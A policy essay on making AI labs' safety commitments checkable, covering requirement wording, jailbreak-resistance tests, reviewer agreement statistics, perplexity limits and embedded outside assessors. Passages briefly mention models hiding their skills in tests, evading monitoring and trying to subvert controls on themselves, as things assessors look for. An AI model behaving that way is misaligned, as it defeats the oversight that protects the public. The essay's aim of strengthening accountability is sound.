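| How to measure it | No test can detect the trigger. OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy |
| The required action | "Halt" can mean stopping all work or only the riskiest part |
| The deadline | The lab can always say that it hasn't finished yet |
| The evidence to publish | The lab may keep its word without anyone being able to confirm it |
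| Who judges | The lab settles disputes by explaining what it meant |
| What follows a breach | xAI exceeded its own numerical limit on dishonesty and released the model anyway |
| How to amend it | The lab can delete the promise just before it applies |

A lab can state some of these, such as who judges and how amendments work, once for a whole document. The trigger, the measure and the action belong in each rule. Stelling and colleagues recommend writing them as linked pairs of thresholds. If a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another, and if the company can't achieve that, it pauses. They also recommend a safety margin in each pair, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

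One part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes fairly close to a commitment that an outsider can check. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. People could still disagree about "several", but only by a few months. The framework also counts a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as Critical, but gives no measure for that.

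Even a good measure can mislead readers who don't know its purpose. In its advice on outside evaluations, OpenAI writes that the most useful reports specify the claim the testers set out to support. A promise can include the same information. For example, "We will test for hacking ability" is weaker than "we will test whether the model can break into a defended company network without help".

### Verbs and requirements

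Engineers at different companies have to build internet software that works together, so they need to know which rules are optional. In 1997 Scott Bradner wrote a short document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, to settle the matter. It is known as RFC 2119, and many later standards use its definitions:

- MUST marks an absolute requirement.
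- SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore the rule in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so must first understand and weigh the consequences.
- MAY means that the action is truly optional.

Writers put the words in capitals to show they are using the defined sense. Bradner advised them to do so sparingly, and to impose requirements only where they are needed for systems to work together or to limit harm.

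The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading labs, writes that developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative. Under RFC 2119's definitions, "may" obliges nobody to do anything. SHOULD would fit better, since a lab would then need a good reason not to hire assessors. RFC 2119 does not require anyone to publish that reason, so a safety framework would have to add that requirement.

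A strong verb doesn't help if the rest of the sentence is vague. "The company MUST apply appropriate safeguards" is an absolute requirement, but it doesn't specify any safeguards. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international engineering standard, tells engineers to write each requirement so that somebody can prove, by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test, that the finished system meets it. It also warns against superlatives, subjective terms, and loopholes such as "if possible" and "as appropriate". An editor following that advice would have cut "most aligned model" and "sufficiently minimize".

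The standard also suggests a sentence pattern of condition, subject, action, object and constraint. A safety rule in that form might read, "When a monitor reports a likely security breach, the duty officer shall stop the training run within 30 minutes."

The two standards differ on some words. In 29148, "shall" marks a binding requirement, "will" only states a fact or an intention, and writers should avoid "must". Labs use "will" for their firmest promises, so an engineer trained on 29148 might mistake those promises for forecasts. Either convention would work in a safety framework, provided the lab states which one it uses.

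### Three rewrites

The numbers in these rewrites are only examples, and a lab would need to choose its own.

The cybersecurity row of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High. This was the line in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Apart from the question of autonomy, it doesn't define "large-scale" or set a deadline. In the biology row, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse "before" external deployment, but in the cybersecurity row it wrote only "for". The critics' reading could become:

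> If OpenAI has rated a model High in cybersecurity, or cannot rule out that rating, it must have the misalignment safeguards in Appendix C.2 in place before running more than 100 copies of the model at once inside the company for any purpose, including tests. This applies whether or not the model is capable of long-range autonomy. Within 30 days, OpenAI must publish a Safeguards Report in which an outside assessor states whether the safeguards were working on the first day.

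If OpenAI prefers its own reading, it could replace the second sentence with "This applies only if the model is also capable of long-range autonomy, which OpenAI must assume unless a published test shows otherwise." Either version would have prevented the argument in February. Under both, OpenAI would have needed the safeguards for any use on that scale, because it had no robust test that could show a lack of autonomy. Both versions would also have covered the test behind the Hugging Face attack, which involved far more than 100 agents.

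The rewrite has drawbacks. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, and a lab could avoid the rule by running 99 copies, even though a handful of capable ones could do serious damage. Some harmless models would need expensive protection. Researchers who have to remove safeguards to measure a model's abilities would need an exception with its own limits.

"Sufficiently minimize" is harder to replace, because OpenAI uses it for the whole risk of severe harm. One part of that risk is that people will trick a model into helping with attacks, and a lab can measure how well it resists:

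> OpenAI must not release a model rated High in cybersecurity until an outside assessor has sent it at least 1,000 forbidden requests, using the most effective jailbreaks known that month, and the model and its safeguards together have blocked at least 99% of them. OpenAI must publish the method and the results. Passing this test does not remove OpenAI's duty to withhold a model that it has other reasons to think could cause severe harm.

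This rule could have changed OpenAI's decision about releasing GPT-6 Astra. If an assessor had measured the same 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported, the company would have needed, before release, filters that caught most of the requests the model didn't refuse.

The size of a test limits how low a failure rate it can show. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So 300 attempts without a failure are good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Real attackers also reuse and share whatever works, so the failure rate in use could be higher than in the test.

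The rewrite covers less than the original phrase. A model could pass the test and still attack someone on its own initiative, or thieves could steal its weights. Nobody knows how to convert a 1% failure rate into a probability of thousands of deaths. For these reasons, the rewrite's last sentence keeps the general duty, although outsiders can't easily check it.

"Benefits all of humanity" has too many meanings to become a single test. OpenAI could keep the phrase as a statement of purpose and attach smaller promises to it:

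> In pursuit of this mission, by 31 December 2027 and every year after that, OpenAI must:
>
> - offer a free version of ChatGPT in every country where the law allows it, and publish the number of users in each
> - ensure that the OpenAI Foundation gives at least $2 billion a year to organisations that OpenAI does not control
> - fund an independent study of who has lost work or income because of its products, and publish it unedited.

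The second promise would cost the foundation about 1% of its shares' value each year. A journalist could check the first two from public records. The third would not prevent any losses, but it would produce information about the people that free access and grants leave out.

However, OpenAI could keep all three promises while AGI made billions of people poorer. Not For Private Gain quotes Brockman, who once said the true mission was for AGI "to go well for humanity", and no list of tasks can guarantee that. The broad sentence also helps directors in situations that nobody foresaw, but outsiders can't use it to tell whether OpenAI is succeeding. OpenAI's more recent promise, in a statement on broad benefit, to distribute AI's benefits "as widely as possible" has the same weakness, since only the company knows what was possible.

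### Testing the wording with two reviewers

A lab can test whether its wording is auditable before publishing it. It gives two outsiders a list of promises and a file of evidence, and asks them to mark each promise as kept or broken, without conferring. It then rewrites the promises and repeats the test with the same evidence. New reviewers should do the second round, because the first pair might remember their verdicts.

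Simple agreement is a misleading measure, since two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer chooses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The following results for 20 promises are invented.

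| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers answer "kept" | 7 | 10 |
| Only the first answers "kept" | 5 | 2 |
| Only the second answers "kept" | 3 | 0 |
| Both answer "broken" | 5 | 8 |
| Agreement (*p*ₒ) | 60% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In both rounds the first reviewer marks 12 of the 20 promises as kept (60%) and the second marks 10 (50%). By chance they would both answer "kept" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and both answer "broken" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 50%. Before the rewrite, the first pair agreed on 60% of the promises, which is little better than chance, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. After the rewrite, agreement is 90% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80.

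The same formula gives a rough kappa for the White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues' two scorers agreed on 75.6% of their judgements, and the final average score was 53%. If each scorer awarded points at about that rate, they would have agreed by chance about half the time, so kappa is roughly 0.5. That is respectable for such loose promises, though the criteria the researchers added probably helped.

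Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most promises. Suppose two reviewers each mark just one of 20 promises as broken, but not the same one. They agree on 90% of the promises, yet kappa is about −0.05, because two people who almost always answer "kept" would agree about that often by chance. The evidence file should therefore include a fair number of clear breaches, invented if necessary. Twenty promises are also too few for a precise result. The rough 95% range is −0.23 to 0.63 for the first kappa in the table and 0.54 to 1 for the second, so a lab would do better to test 100.

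A high kappa doesn't make a promise worth having. Reviewers would agree perfectly about whether a lab had published a blog post by Friday.

### A precise measure can miss the point

The most common objection to numerical promises is that companies will satisfy the number and ignore its purpose. For example, before 2002, US companies could often keep a partnership off their balance sheets if outsiders supplied at least 3% of its capital. The energy company Enron built partnerships around that figure and used them to hide its debts.

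The leading AI labs had a similar argument in late 2026. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". To pass each limit, a lab would have to demonstrate that "sufficient safeguards are in place", in OpenAI's words. They suggested perplexity as a shared measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures and argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

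To measure perplexity, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it gives to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

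A perplexity limit is useful because it is a number, and a lab can't easily argue about what it meant by a number. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considered a perplexity limit much better than a limit on computing power, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. The computing threshold in California's SB 53 has the same weakness.

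Perplexity scores from two labs may not be comparable. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 500 bits. The first model's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, which gives 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 2² = 4. The second splits it into 200 longer tokens, which gives 2.5 bits per token and a perplexity of about 5.7. The second model's score looks worse even though it predicts the passage just as well. Labs could fix this by measuring bits per character, but they would also have to agree on the text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

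On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He also described three drawbacks, which a Chinese news report on his post sets out with examples (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026).

Kaplan's main objection is that the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

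He also thinks that a lab could easily evade the limit by changing its training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z", which a lab could surely build. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly whenever a "Z" came up, which would raise its perplexity.

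Kaplan's third worry is that a safety limit on pretraining could make models less safe, because it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The first objection has the best evidence. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 might have had almost no effect in that time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models and estimated that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall (52%, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%). If that holds for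 the leading labs, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would transfer so neatly, particularly if labs had no other way to improve their models.

The measure would still be useful, since halving the speed of progress would be a large effect for one number. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other proposals. They also consider it harder to game than a promise to "write a viable safety case", because it at least uses a concrete metric. Pachocki himself had said that leaving out later training was a problem, and had proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements.

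Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track monitoring and AI's share of research work. Using several measures makes gaming harder, but only if the rule specifies how they combine. If crossing any one limit triggers the duty, a lab must stay below all four to avoid it, but if the duty requires crossing all four, the lab can avoid it by staying below whichever is easiest.

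The proposal has larger gaps than those related to perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The education researcher Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh for an opening offer in a negotiation, which OpenAI gave up some secrecy to make. But of the ten parts of a checkable promise, the proposal supplies only the measure, and its "sufficient safeguards" are no better defined than those in the Preparedness Framework.

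### Rules that age badly

The second objection is that precise rules soon go out of date, as the US export controls on fast computers did. Labs do need to be able to change their rules, but outsiders need to see the changes and have time to object.

A dated change log is the easiest remedy. For each change, the lab gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason. The lab should also mark which changes loosen a rule, since readers can miss a change from "will" to "may" in a 30-page document.

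A notice period delays a change after the lab announces it. Stricter rules could apply at once and looser ones after, say, 60 days, with the old rule continuing to cover any model already in training. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025. Under a 60-day notice period, that change would not have taken effect until 13 July, so the company would have had to meet the older standard first or admit that it couldn't. The drawback is that a lab would have to keep a badly mistaken rule for two months. An emergency exception could help, if an outside body had to approve it.

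A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless the lab renews it. This forces the lab to review old thresholds, but it also lets the lab escape a duty by doing nothing. It is safer for only the threshold to expire. If the lab hasn't replaced the threshold by that date, it can't release a new model that the rule would have covered. The age of OpenAI's framework shows why missing a review date needs to have a consequence.

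The two objections also interact. A lab that fears being penalized for breaking a specific rule may prefer not to write one, so these procedures have to make specific rules tolerable for the lab as well. A company is more likely to promise a 99% block rate if it knows how to correct the figure later.

### Who could judge

Someone also has to decide whether a lab kept its promise, and that person needs access to evidence the public will never see. The lab can write a safety case and let others challenge it. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument for a safety case: the model is unable to do the dangerous thing, controls would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. Each can fail in a different way, so reviewers need to know which one the lab relies on. If the lab argues inability, for example, the reviewer should ask whether the model could have hidden its skills in the tests.

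In September OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in training, covering technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents, and said it was working on a framework to codify them. But a promise to write a safety case doesn't guarantee a convincing one, and the company writing it wants to continue training, so the safety case constrains the company only if somebody else can reject it.

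Outside assessors who work inside a lab are better placed to check its commitments. After Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and rules on publication.

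Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one agreement in detail:

- Transluce's staff have six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use.
- They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many past transcripts and safety case documents.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
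- OpenAI pays for computing but not for the assessors' work.
- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that are only in internal use. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee gets the full version.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, testing and internal use. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

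NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI appeared to be walking back the pledge, because it presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's promise. It is too early to call the promise broken, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027. "Employee-level" is fairly clear wording, and critics identified the shortfall within days.

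The publication terms matter more for checking promises, since both the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and the Hugging Face attack involved internal use or testing. If an assessor found a similar problem in a model that OpenAI had not released, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. OpenAI reasonably wants to protect unreleased products and repair flaws before attackers read about them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A delay with a fixed end would serve both OpenAI and the public better than a ban. The assessors could also publish one sentence on whether the company had followed its framework, without describing the model.

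Transluce's job is to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo's is to look for subversion. Neither has agreed to check OpenAI's compliance with the Preparedness Framework line by line, as an auditor would. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to make such audits normal. AVERI works on what audits should cover and how far people can trust the results, but does not audit companies itself. It has proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, outsiders run tests with limited access, much as they do now. At the highest, the evidence would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries that distrust each other.

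An auditor still needs a standard, preferably one the lab did not write. US accounting, the model Gallagher suggested, separates these jobs. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the rules for company accounts. Its members have to leave their previous employers, and it publishes drafts for comment. Much of its money comes from fees on listed companies, so no single company can threaten its budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, gives the rules legal force. Private firms audit the accounts, and since the Enron scandal a separate board has inspected those firms.

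The comparison has limits. Accountants had centuries of practice to draw on, and the accounting board often takes years to finish a rule, but the methods for testing AI models change every few months. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Transluce avoids that problem by refusing payment, but an unpaid six-week pilot can't become a permanent system for every lab.

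An independent body for AI could start with the parts that change slowly. It could define "deployment", "internal use" and "safeguard", set a standard format for change logs, and require every framework to name the person who decides and the evidence the lab will publish. Evaluators have begun something similar for their own work with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use to report its working conditions. The body could add technical thresholds later, with expiry dates, after seeing a few such thresholds fail.
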